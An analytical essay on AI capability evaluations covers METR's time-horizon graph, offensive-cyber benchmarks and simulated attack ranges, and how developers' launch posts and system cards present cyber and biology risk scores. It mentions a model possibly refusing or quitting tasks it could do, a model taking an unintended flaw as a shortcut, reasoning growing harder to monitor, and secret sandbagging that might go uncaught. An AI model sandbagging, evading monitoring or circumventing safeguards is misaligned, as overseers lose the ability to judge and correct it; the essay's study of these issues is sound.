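The graph was most famous just as METR was running out of tasks that the best models failed. In 2025 the leading models had horizons of one to four hours, but only 14 of the original 170 tasks were in that range. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded at about 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours, yet its 50% horizon was 59 minutes. It had failed all six tasks in the next range up, most of them hacking contests, and those failures lowered the whole curve.

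By February 2026 the shortage of tasks had moved to the top of the range. METR's suite had 19 software-engineering tasks that METR estimated would take a person more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. With so few failures, METR could not estimate the model's time horizon precisely. The top of its interval, 66 hours, was 12 times the bottom, compared with four times for GPT-5. If horizons double every three to four months, the interval covers about a year of progress.

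In its progress report for that winter, METR described even the enlarged suite as "nearly saturated". In April, Lee (2026) wrote in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the most famous chart in AI might soon be obsolete. On May 8, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with an estimated time horizon of 16 hours or more, and posted its warning about measurements above 16 hours.

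Cotra doubts that the obvious remedy, writing longer tasks, will work indefinitely. Debugging one failing test might take an hour, and several people could not usefully share the work. In a month-long project, though, one person can build an online shop's checkout page while another builds its stock system. Most projects that take years may be bundles of tasks that take a few weeks each.

If that is right, an AI that reliably completes 80-hour tasks might be able to make progress on projects of any size, with some copies planning and others doing the pieces. Its time horizon would then mean little. Cotra thinks this probably won't work fully, since dividing a six-month project into pieces that need no shared understanding could itself take two months. A colleague has suggested measuring difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need.

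### The November 2026 update

METR published a new version of the graph on November 20, 2026. Kinniment and colleagues had added much longer tasks and open-ended ones that call for judgment. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can do tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, the horizon grows about tenfold a year, compared with 3.3-fold at a seven-month doubling time. Faisal's headline omits the success rate, as does Thompson's 14-hour figure.

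The result, a working week of 40 hours, fits the earlier ones. Starting from 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in February, the time horizon would reach about 46 hours by September, when OpenAI launched Astra, if it doubled every 3.6 months, and 24 hours if it doubled every seven. The result is much closer to the 46-hour figure.

But most of the human times in the new suite are estimates, because few people will spend weeks on a test task. Estimated times probably distorted METR's result for SWE-bench Verified, so the 3.6-month figure could change once METR has timed more people.

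The models did worse on open-ended tasks. In one, METR asked them to design new AI evaluations and had its researchers score the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*, says that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another task, the models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did.

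Models improved even at designing evaluations. METR rated the best designs from a year earlier "clearly below the bar" and those from newer models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar". Evidently a design can pass that bar and still not be one METR would use. The update includes only a few such tasks, so it gives little idea of how fast models are improving at them. Matt Putz, one of the researchers, expects such trends to remain hard to establish.

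The most likely reason for the difference is that developers train most heavily on work that a program can grade, such as code and mathematics. It may take months to learn whether a new research direction was a good choice. Epoch AI found a similar pattern when it studied whether progress had sped up. The three measures that showed an acceleration were concentrated in programming and mathematics. Epoch AI did not see a speed-up on WeirdML V2, a test in a format that developers had not focused on in recent training, but it had too little early data to be confident.

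### The dispute over real work

A day after METR's update, the author and investor Naam (2026) argued in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that horizons on real work are far shorter than the graph suggests. Naam worked out 80% horizons from data on staff use of AI agents at OpenAI, published two days before the update, and at Google, included in the model card for Gemini 4. Faisal gives these horizons as about nine minutes at Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes at OpenAI.

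METR has not measured every recent model, so Naam compared these with estimates based on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. He also compared them with the *AI 2027* scenario.

| What Naam compared with real work, at 80% success | Times OpenAI's horizon | Times Google's horizon |
|---|---|---|
| The same model's METR horizon, estimated from its ECI score | 33 | 41 |
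| The original *AI 2027* scenario | 111 | 114 |
| The best model on September 1, estimated from ECI scores | 133 | 177 |

The first row is the fairest comparison because it compares each company's model with itself. The last row compares a company's internal results with the best model from any developer, whose time horizon Naam puts at 26.7 hours. METR's new figure for Astra also supports the lower ratios. In METR's original data, 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, so a working week at 50% would mean roughly 7 to 10 hours at 80%. Multiplying OpenAI's 16 minutes by 33 gives about nine hours, which falls within that range.

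OpenAI's own figures confirm a large gap between METR's tasks and real work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. That implies a 50% horizon of about two hours on OpenAI's real work, roughly a twentieth of the working-week horizon that METR's tasks give for Astra. Success also varied widely by type of task. Agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of tasks that involved writing inference code, the software that runs a finished model.

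Naam's second claim, that real-work horizons are also growing far more slowly than METR's graph implies, fits these data less well. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that the success rate on the two-to-four-hour tasks rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. If success falls with task length as steeply as it did for GPT-5 in METR's tests, the horizon doubled 1.8 times in those seven months, or once every 3.8 months, which is almost METR's rate.

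Naam measured growth at 80% success, and only from June to October, so both findings could be right. Agents may be getting better at hard tasks faster than they are becoming reliable at easy ones. OpenAI's staff may also have changed which tasks they handed to agents.

Part of the gap in levels probably comes from whose working time is used to measure task length. METR times people who are new to a project, and on METR's own code they took 5 to 18 times as long as its staff. If OpenAI and Google count the hours of their experienced employees, adjusting for that difference alone could reduce the ratios of 33 and 41 to between 2 and 8. The rest would reflect messier work and stricter standards for what counts as finished.

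Naam lists three replies from critics. One is that the ECI may be a poor basis for estimating METR horizons. This objection affects his exact ratios, but OpenAI's 46% does not depend on the ECI.

Another is that some of the tasks in the companies' data may be impossible. If 15% of tasks at every length were impossible, a model would have to complete 94% of the possible ones to succeed at 80% overall. On GPT-5's curve from METR's tests, this would cut the 80% horizon from 25 minutes to about 5. The 50% horizon would fall much less, so Naam's choice of an 80% success rate may exaggerate the gap.

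The third reply is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Naam has hardly any Anthropic data to test this. He calls the company irresponsible for not releasing figures as detailed as OpenAI's and for redacting the most compelling evidence from METR's assessment of its research.

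## Offensive-cyber tests in launch announcements, 2024 to 2026

Several of the long tasks that Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed in METR's suite were hacking contests. Such contests also supplied one of the first public tests developers used to show how well their models can attack computer systems.

These offensive-cyber tests come in four kinds. The least realistic are contest puzzles. Two harder kinds require a model to reproduce a known software flaw or to turn one into a working attack. In the most realistic kind, the model must break into a simulated company network. Academics built the main public tests of the first three kinds, while the simulated networks come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that assesses AI risks.

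### Puzzles from hacking contests

In a capture-the-flag contest, teams look for a weakness the organisers have planted in a small program or website, and use it to get a secret string called the flag. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) collected 40 of these puzzles from four professional-level competitions. The Stanford researchers were interested in risk from the start. A 2023 US executive order had called for more work on measuring AI's cyber risks, and the tests that AISI and OpenAI already used were not open to outsiders.

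A model solves a Cybench puzzle by finding the right flag. Cybench rates each puzzle by how long the first human team took to solve it, which ranged from 2 minutes to almost 25 hours. In August 2024 the best models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved only puzzles that had taken the first team 11 minutes or less. By April 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview had both scored 100% on the 35 puzzles that Anthropic ran, and Anthropic considered the test saturated.

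Contamination may explain some of this rise. The puzzles date from 2022 to 2024, and Zhang and colleagues published a solution to each one to prove that it was solvable. But models also improved on AISI's own puzzles. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that no model could complete the expert-level ones before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of attempts.

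### Reproducing known flaws

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tests models on flaws that programmers made by accident, unlike contest puzzles, which are small and meant to be solved. It uses 1,507 past flaws from 188 open-source projects, taken from the records of a Google service that searches for bugs automatically. The model gets the old code and a short description of the flaw, and has to write an input that triggers it.

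The input must set off an error detector in the unpatched version of the program but not in the patched one. This shows that the model triggered the target flaw and not another bug. Human experts need about five hours to reproduce a known flaw from a public report.

The Berkeley team presented CyberGym as a general measure of progress in cybersecurity, useful to defenders as well as to people worried about attackers. The agents in the study found 34 previously unknown flaws, which the team reported to the affected projects.

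The first scores were low. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 17.9%, and GPT-5 scored 22.0% with extended thinking and 7.7% without it. By April 2026, Opus 4.6 scored 66.6% and Mythos Preview 83.1%, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. Wang, Shi and colleagues had checked for contamination using more recent flaws and found no strong effect. That check provides little evidence about the 2026 models, because the newest flaw in the set dates from April 2025.

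### Writing working exploits

An input that crashes a program shows that a flaw exists, but an attacker usually wants to control the program. An exploit is code that uses a flaw to gain that control. In May 2026, two groups published tests of whether models can write exploits.

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tests how far models get between a crash and full control. Both researchers work at Carnegie Mellon University, and Brumley also works at the security company Bugcrowd. The benchmark uses 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. Google offers $10,000 for the first working exploit of each flaw, so a model that succeeds is doing work that professionals are paid for.

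The model receives the faulty code, a description of the flaw and the official fix. A program scores its work on up to 16 steps, from reaching the faulty line to running any code the attacker chooses. The program sets random challenges at the higher steps, so a memorised answer won't pass. Lee and Brumley limited each attempt to 300 turns, each consisting of one round of thinking and one use of a tool. A time limit would have penalised models on slow servers, and a cost limit expensive models.

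The eight publicly available models often caused crashes but seldom got much further. Only one of them, GPT-5.5, reached the top step, on one flaw, and it needed OpenAI's own scaffold. Mythos Preview reached the top step on 18 of the 41 flaws. Anthropic's account of the results, *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), reports 21 when it includes runs in which the scaffold reminded the model of its remaining budget.

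Cheng and colleagues also describe one exploit that is hard to explain as memorization. Public exploits for the flaw it targets worked only some of the time. Lee and the person who wrote one of them had privately discussed a more reliable approach but dismissed it as too complex. Mythos Preview used this approach, although nobody had published it for that flaw.

The other test, *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), covers more kinds of software. Its 898 tasks are built from real flaws: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel. The model starts with an input that triggers the flaw, which is roughly where a CyberGym task ends, and must retrieve a flag that only unauthorised code can reach. An AI judge then reads the record of the attempt to confirm that the model used the intended flaw.

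Researchers at four academic institutions designed ExploitGym. Their co-authors at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on the design and arranged access to models with safeguards off. The paper groups the test with other work on dangerous capabilities and cautions that higher scores do not necessarily mean "better or safer models overall".

With a two-hour limit and the usual software defences turned off, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks and GPT-5.5 on 120. The judge did not count another 69 flags that Mythos Preview captured by using a different flaw or another shortcut. Excluding them makes comparisons between models fairer, but an attacker could use any method that worked, so Mythos Preview's total of 226 is probably the better measure of danger.

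Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded on seven tasks, compared with 15 for the older Opus 4.6. Opus 4.7 spent an average of 14 minutes on each task and Opus 4.6 spent 67, so the newer model may have refused or stopped early on tasks it could have done.

### Simulated company networks

A real attack on a company can involve dozens of steps across many computers. AISI tests whether models can carry out such attacks on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for practising attacks. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that the institute, which aims to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI, has studied more than 30 leading models.

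The first range a model solved was The Last Ones, which simulates an attack on a small company. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete its 32 steps. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the goal as stealing sensitive data from a protected internal database. The steps are grouped into nine milestones so that testers can measure partial progress.

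In April 2026, Mythos Preview completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 steps and never finished. An attacker can retry after a failure, so a 30% success rate that a buyer might regard as poor can still be dangerous. If each attempt independently has a 30% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in five attempts is 83%.

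AISI cautioned that the range was easier than a real network because it had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Mythos Preview failed a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system.

Both results were soon out of date. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3, and solved Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, the improvement on The Last Ones could be luck, but no model had solved Cooling Tower before. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts.

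AISI also estimates time horizons for cyber tasks at an 80% success rate. The Decoder reports that AISI's estimate of their doubling time fell from about 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026, and that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then "substantially exceeded" the faster trend.

### From system card to launch post

Cyber scores first appeared mostly in system cards. Wang, Shi and colleagues note that the system cards for Claude and the Chinese models Kimi and GLM all use CyberGym. In a system card, a high score is evidence that a model may need stronger safeguards.

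Anthropic made the danger a central part of its launch of Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026. The *System Card* (2026) called it Anthropic's most capable model so far, but the company did not release it to the public. It gave access through Project Glasswing, a programme for using the model to secure critical software. In a post the same day, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) called the model "strikingly capable at computer security tasks".

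Cheng and colleagues later named Mythos Preview's skill at writing exploits as one of the main reasons for its restricted release. In April, no public exploit test was hard enough to measure the model, so Anthropic's evidence was a set of previously unknown flaws that the model had found and exploited. The company published the model's ExploitBench and ExploitGym results six weeks later, once those tests existed.

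By June developers were competing on cyber scores. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with safeguards on and Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards. OpenAI then released GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.5 for verified defenders. Neowin's headline, *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark*, referred to CyberGym, on which GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 85.6% and Mythos 5 scored 83.8%. The difference is about 27 of 1,507 tasks, and some of it could be due to chance.

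In September OpenAI put a cyber score in the second paragraph of its launch post for GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model. The paragraph lists the model's 100% on ExploitBench immediately after near-perfect scores on a mathematics test and a puzzle test, and uses the word "saturates" for all three. TechSpot's *OpenAI welcomes the "AGI era" with GPT-6 Astra* (2026) repeated the ExploitBench score and put the Critical rating in its headline.

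| Model | CyberGym | ExploitBench | ExploitGym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 66.6% | 0 of 41 | 1.7% (2-hour limit) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 83.1% | 18 of 41 | 17.5% (2-hour limit) |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.8% | 0 of 41 | 13.4% (2-hour limit) |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 83.8% | – | 28.4% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 85.6% | – | 39.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | – | 70% | 22.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 78.5% | 30.3% (no time limit) |
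| GPT-6 Astra | – | 100% | 42.4% (no time limit) |

The ExploitGym column combines results from different test conditions. The academics gave models two hours, while OpenAI removed a six-hour limit for Astra and Sol. OpenAI says removing the limit made little difference because both models are fast. Its launch table shows Astra 12 points ahead of Sol but omits GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI had released in June and which Astra beat by only about 3 points.

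In November Anthropic reported a score for Claude Mythos 5.2 on CVE Rediscovery, an internal test named after the public catalogue of known software flaws. Keeping a test internal helps protect it from contamination, but outsiders can't rerun it or check how hard it is.

### What the perfect score leaves out

OpenAI did not fully trust the 100% score on ExploitBench either, because the flaws it tests are public and contamination was possible. It built a new version from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. Astra scored 39.0% on the new version and Sol scored 5.5%.

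The drop from 100% to 39% does not measure contamination, because the new version also requires attacks on official releases of Chrome, and OpenAI warns that some of the 20 flaws may be impossible to exploit under the test's conditions. Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws during the test, which is hard to explain as memorization.

The new test separates the two models much better than the original, which was saturated. Astra's score was about 1.3 times Sol's on the original and seven times Sol's on the new one. Some of that gap comes from the 300-turn limit, which Sol often reached. With fewer limits, Sol scored 11.5%, but Astra's score was still more than three times as high.

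### The Critical rating

OpenAI had rated its earlier models, including Sol, no higher than High for cybersecurity. In August 2026 it said it could not rule out Critical for Astra, and on September 1 it concluded that Astra had reached that level. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the launch two days later, begins with the rating.

A model is Critical if it can, without human help, find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, critical real-world systems and write working exploits for them. A model is also Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a broad goal.

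ExploitBench specifies which flaw to exploit and supplies the fix, so it tests neither condition. A model that scored 100% might still be unable to find a flaw itself, so the ExploitBench score, though the most advertised, was some of the weakest evidence for the rating.

OpenAI's expert-led tests are much more relevant. In them, Astra ran without its production safeguards and found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, then built working attacks on both. Irregular also observed Astra finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws that Sol had missed, including one in a widely used database system.

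It is less clear that these results amount to "many" hardened systems. OpenAI publicly described only a few, and Irregular gave only general descriptions because some of the flaws may still exist in deployed systems. OpenAI may have had more evidence than it could safely publish. It also had good reason to decide early, because delaying a product unnecessarily would do less harm than leaving a dangerous model without adequate safeguards.

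### Zero Energy

AISI published stronger evidence for the second condition three months later, on December 1. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range so far, which simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. Unlike The Last Ones, it has strong security controls, and AISI did not plant a way in.

AISI spent five months designing and building the range. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the American security company SpecterOps helped build it and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security. The model starts with a connection to the network but no login details. It succeeds if it proves it has administrative control of the research systems.

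GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in mid-November, solved the range in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra solved it in 11, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every run. AISI ran all three models with their cyber safeguards off.

The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. AISI said the results supported OpenAI's Critical rating for both Astra models, so the rating no longer depends only on the word of OpenAI, which critics accuse of marketing danger. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) quotes AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete: "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

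Success rates no longer distinguish the two Astra models, although 12 successes in 12 runs are consistent with a true success rate as low as about 74%. The models still differ in time and cost. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50.

AISI listed several ways the range was easier to attack than a well-run company network. The computers ran automatic protection, but no security team watched for intruders. A real team would have had plenty of time to notice something in 15 hours. AISI had turned off one Windows defence for technical reasons, and the systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. A configuration mistake also let the models reach internal services that AISI had meant to put behind another barrier.

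The network was also unusual because it was small and used no cloud services. These conditions make it hard to say how the Astra models would perform against a particular company. But they don't explain the difference between the models, because Sol had failed on the same range.

### Why a selling point is also a warning

The ability to exploit software flaws is useful to both attackers and defenders. A company may have thousands of reported flaws and too few programmers to fix them all at once. A working exploit shows which flaws are urgent, and trying to exploit a flaw again after the repair shows whether the fix works. A defender therefore has good reason to prefer the model with the higher ExploitGym score.

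A government has to consider everyone else who might use the model, including people who get around its safeguards. In OpenAI's tests of such attempts, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for Sol. Determined attackers can still make many requests, and OpenAI relies on monitoring to catch some of those the model lets through. After the Zero Energy results, the NCSC urged organisations to reassess their risks.

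Most of Astra's customers were not governments or security teams, and the version they received would not write exploits. The score could still impress them as a sign of general ability. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports AISI's view that cyber skill increasingly comes from general improvements in programming and autonomy, without specific training. If so, an exploit score is also some evidence of how well a model handles long, difficult programming work.

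Developers argue that publishing these results helps defenders prepare. In May 2026, Cheng and colleagues expected models as capable as Mythos Preview to be widely available within 6 to 12 months. They argued that misjudging a model's abilities does more harm as those abilities grow, and called for more public tests written by experts. OpenAI similarly argues that defenders need to act quickly because AI helps them find weaknesses faster but also makes those weaknesses easier to exploit.

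This is a good argument for publishing the results, but not for putting the 100% at the top of a launch post. A defender deciding how quickly to install browser updates would learn more from the 39% on flaws less than about three months old, which OpenAI put further down, in the cybersecurity section.

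## What launch posts promote and what system cards keep, autumn 2026

OpenAI opened its launch post for GPT-6 Astra with the model's 100% score on ExploitBench, but reported all its biological-risk scores only in the system card. Anthropic and Google also featured cybersecurity prominently in their autumn launches. Comparing the launch posts with the system cards shows which risk tests become headlines, which we couldn't learn from the history of a single test.

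### The same model in two documents

OpenAI's launch post calls Astra "the world's most intelligent and aligned model" and first mentions its Critical rating well down the page, under cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) puts that rating first in a list of the most important things to know about the launch. Neither the launch post nor the list mentions that OpenAI also treats Astra as High for biological and chemical risk, meaning it could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known severe threat.

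The scores below are Astra's unless the row names another model. For the Claude models, the launch column refers to the results table on Anthropic's product page.

| Test | What it was built to measure | Launch material | System card |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Turning known browser flaws into attacks | 100%, "saturates" | 100%, perhaps "artificially inflated" |
| ExploitBench, June–August 2026 | The same, with new flaws | 39.0% | "Much higher" success than Sol |
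| ExploitGym | Writing exploits for more kinds of software | 42.4% | Evidence for the Critical rating |
| SRE-Bench | Working out how a program functions without its source code | 88.0% | Evidence for the Critical rating |
| SEC-Bench Pro | Finding flaws in browser engines | 85.4% | Evidence for the Critical rating |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Practical help with virus experiments | Absent | 55.8%, above a threshold of 31% |
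| ProtocolQA, from LAB-Bench | Usefulness in biology research | Absent | 41.4%, below a threshold of 54% |
| TroubleshootingBench | Fixing errors in unpublished lab procedures | Absent | 48.4%, above a threshold of 36.4% |
| Tacit knowledge test | Hands-on know-how relevant to biological threats | Absent | 63.3%, or 90% with refusals counted as correct; threshold 80% |
| WMDP | Knowledge that could help an attacker | Absent | 84.8%, as the baseline for another experiment |
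| GeneBench Pro | Genetics research | 37.1%, under "Science and Health" | Not used for the biology rating |
| LifeSciBench | Life-science research | 60.3%, under "Science and Health" | Not used for the biology rating |
| MedChemBench | Medicinal chemistry | 49.3%, under "Science and Health" | Not used for the biology rating |
| CyScenarioBench (Mythos 5.2) | Cyber skill | 76.3% | Details of the method |
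| Binder design (Mythos 5.2) | Designing proteins that attach to a target | 85.1% | Details of the method |
| Trial with expert teams (Mythos 5.2) | Whether a model can stand in for scarce experts | Absent | No plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility |

OpenAI used six automated tests to judge Astra's cyber skill. The launch post includes five of them but not the sixth, Sandbox Bench, which is internal. The system card also describes ten biology tests of OpenAI's own, two of which the company is retiring. None of the ten is in the launch post.

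Where a test is in both documents, the system card is more cautious. The launch post calls the ExploitBench result "a perfect score", but only the system card explains that Astra had five attempts at each flaw and needed just one full success. The launch post acknowledges concerns about exposure to old flaws, but only the system card gives an example. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the 2023 flaw it had been given, then recalled a different flaw from 2024 and used that to take control. The task was meant to test whether Astra could build an attack from a given flaw, which it did not do in that attempt.

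OpenAI treats tests of a model's behaviour similarly. The launch post's introduction says that Astra went beyond its authorised target in 0% of cases on a test of very hard or impossible tasks. Much further down, OpenAI reports that Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and that it takes the decline seriously. OpenAI is blunter in the system card, writing that if the model secretly tried to underperform on tests, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably."

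Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives cybersecurity its own section. The results table on the company's product page for Fable has two cybersecurity rows, but both show scores for Mythos 5.2, which is the same model with fewer safeguards and is available only by application. Fable passes many cybersecurity questions to a weaker model. The page labels the scores correctly, but it advertises Fable with an ability that most Fable buyers won't get.

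Google went furthest in promoting a model's cyber skill. *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) sums up the model in one sentence, crediting it with "state-of-the-art cybersecurity and long horizon capabilities". *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot* (Franzen, 2026) reports that only selected cybersecurity defenders got access at first, while Google worked on the model's safeguards.

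The system cards for Kimi and GLM, Chinese open-weight models that anyone can download, include CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known flaws. Users can strip the safeguards from a downloaded model, so a score measured without safeguards reflects capabilities available to every user. Only a few approved customers can use Astra or Mythos without safeguards.

### Biology tests that stay in the system card

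The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) comes from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks. Each of its 322 questions describes a problem in a virology laboratory, sometimes with a picture, and lists four to ten statements. The model must pick all the true statements and no false ones, so guessing rarely works. The VCT tests practical knowledge that people usually learn at the bench, because lacking it may be what stops a novice from producing a dangerous virus.

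SecureBio gave the VCT to 36 expert virologists, who averaged 22.1%. OpenAI set its warning threshold at 31%, about the score of the 80th-percentile expert. Astra scored 55.8%, two and a half times the experts' average. OpenAI opened its 2024 launch post for o1 by claiming that the model beat PhD-level experts on GPQA. The VCT result would support a similar claim about virologists, by a much wider margin, but OpenAI did not make that claim in Astra's launch post.

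SecureBio also tested a pre-release version of Astra, which scored 57.8% on the VCT, the highest score SecureBio had seen. Astra did no better than Sol on some of SecureBio's other tests. Anthropic used the VCT in its June 2026 system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as evidence about its CB-1 threshold. A model at that threshold could significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. The results table for Fable 5.2 has no virology test.

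FutureHouse, the nonprofit that later audited the biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam, built LAB-Bench to measure how useful models are for everyday research work, such as finding papers, reading figures and spotting faults in laboratory procedures. OpenAI now uses 108 of the questions about procedures, known as ProtocolQA, as a risk test, with the answer options removed to make them harder. ProtocolQA is the only one of OpenAI's four tests for the High level on which Astra fell short of the threshold, which OpenAI had based on the scores of 19 scientists with PhDs. SWE-bench Verified, by contrast, was first used to track risk and later to advertise models.

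WMDP, short for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, is a set of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity from the Center for AI Safety and its collaborators. The questions stand in for knowledge that could help an attacker, without asking for the most dangerous details. Researchers also use them to check whether they have removed such knowledge from a model. OpenAI reports Astra's WMDP score only as the baseline for an experiment in which it told the model to do badly on purpose.

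These scores are harder to interpret than most, because a model with good safeguards refuses many of the questions. On the tacit knowledge test, Astra answered 38 of 60 questions correctly and declined to answer another 16 fully. Counting those 16 as wrong gives 63%, well below the 80% threshold. OpenAI also counts them as correct, to get a cautious upper limit of 90%. SecureBio leaves refused questions out, which would give 86% here. OpenAI treats the threshold as passed, which both of the last two methods support.

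The High and CB-1 levels concern help for novices. Developers test separately, and in different ways, whether a model could help experts make something new and worse. OpenAI has four tests for this, all built on laboratory data and three of them new. In one, the model predicts which altered virus shells will package successfully, a skill useful in gene therapy. Astra scored 0.528, compared with Sol's 0.529 and a threshold of 0.600. Astra also fell short of the threshold on the other three tests.

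Anthropic's equivalent threshold is CB-2. In an outside review of the company's findings on Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR explains that the assessment now centres on whether a model can replace or greatly speed up expert researchers. Anthropic tests this partly through trials with people. In one trial, participants had 16 hours and the help of Mythos 5.2, according to the system card as quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Some worked on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and others on a problem about rare earths.

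Graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days without the model, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. But no plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how new its ideas were. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2. The results table doesn't mention that an estimated 15 days of expert work was done in 16 hours, though a company might be expected to advertise such a result.

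### The biology that developers promote

Developers do advertise their models' skill in biology, but they use other tests. The Astra launch post gives scores for GeneBench Pro, LifeSciBench and MedChemBench, and presents the model as a major advance for scientific discovery. For Fable 5.2, Anthropic lists Mythos 5.2's score for designing proteins that bind to a target, an early step in making many drugs. The Decoder reported that, at the June launch of Mythos 5, Anthropic said its protein designers had found the model sped up parts of drug design tenfold.

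The promoted tests and the risk tests require overlapping skills. OpenAI used to have a risk test in which the model predicted which of five proteins would bind to a target, because success could indicate an ability to design dangerous biological agents. Anthropic promotes a closely related skill as protein design. Knowing how to rescue a failed virus culture is also useful in a vaccine laboratory. So the skill alone does not determine which tests companies advertise. Whether the test is framed around a drug or a pathogen seems to matter more.

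### Why a score gets promoted

Commercial demand explains much of the pattern, because companies can use models that write exploits to defend their own software. Anthropic and OpenAI both run programmes that give approved security teams freer access to their models, and a high cyber score helps sell that access. Customers also want models that can program and finish long tasks, which SWE-bench Verified and the time horizon measure.

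Customer demand explains less well why launch posts omit virology scores. Anthropic also has an access programme for life scientists, some of whom would presumably value a model that outperforms most virologists at troubleshooting. Life scientists are a much smaller market than software companies, but adding a line to a results table takes almost no effort, and OpenAI included a test of converting scanned string-quartet sheet music.

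The biology results may not have been news. Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated Critical for cybersecurity, but OpenAI was already testing earlier models against the High level in biology, with similar results on some tests. That could explain why the biology rating is missing from the system card's opening list. It doesn't explain the choice of scores in the launch post, because OpenAI promoted Astra's LifeSciBench result even though Astra beat Sol by only 0.4 points.

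Comparability may be another reason. A score is more useful in an advertisement if rivals have one too, and in biology they often don't. OpenAI says it left the two Claude Fable models out of its three life-science comparisons because they refuse most of the questions. Independent testers had similar trouble. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that in every evaluation the model refused some prompts or passed them to Claude Opus 4.8, so some answers came from a different model.

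Developers advertise scores that can't be compared with their rivals'. OpenAI's table has no rival's score for any of the three life-science tests, and Anthropic's protein-design row contains only Claude models. On CyScenarioBench, Anthropic lists Mythos 5.2 at 76.3% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber at 61%, but it explains in a footnote that the two companies' models were tested on different tasks, so a buyer can conclude very little from the 15-point gap.

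The credibility of an outside test matters even less. The VCT was not promoted, even though SecureBio is independent of the developers and the test has a human baseline, which ExploitBench lacks. OpenAI's tables include results from its own test, MedChemBench, and Anthropic's include results from its own, CVE Rediscovery. Outside testing may make a claim more persuasive, but developers evidently don't consider it necessary for promotion.

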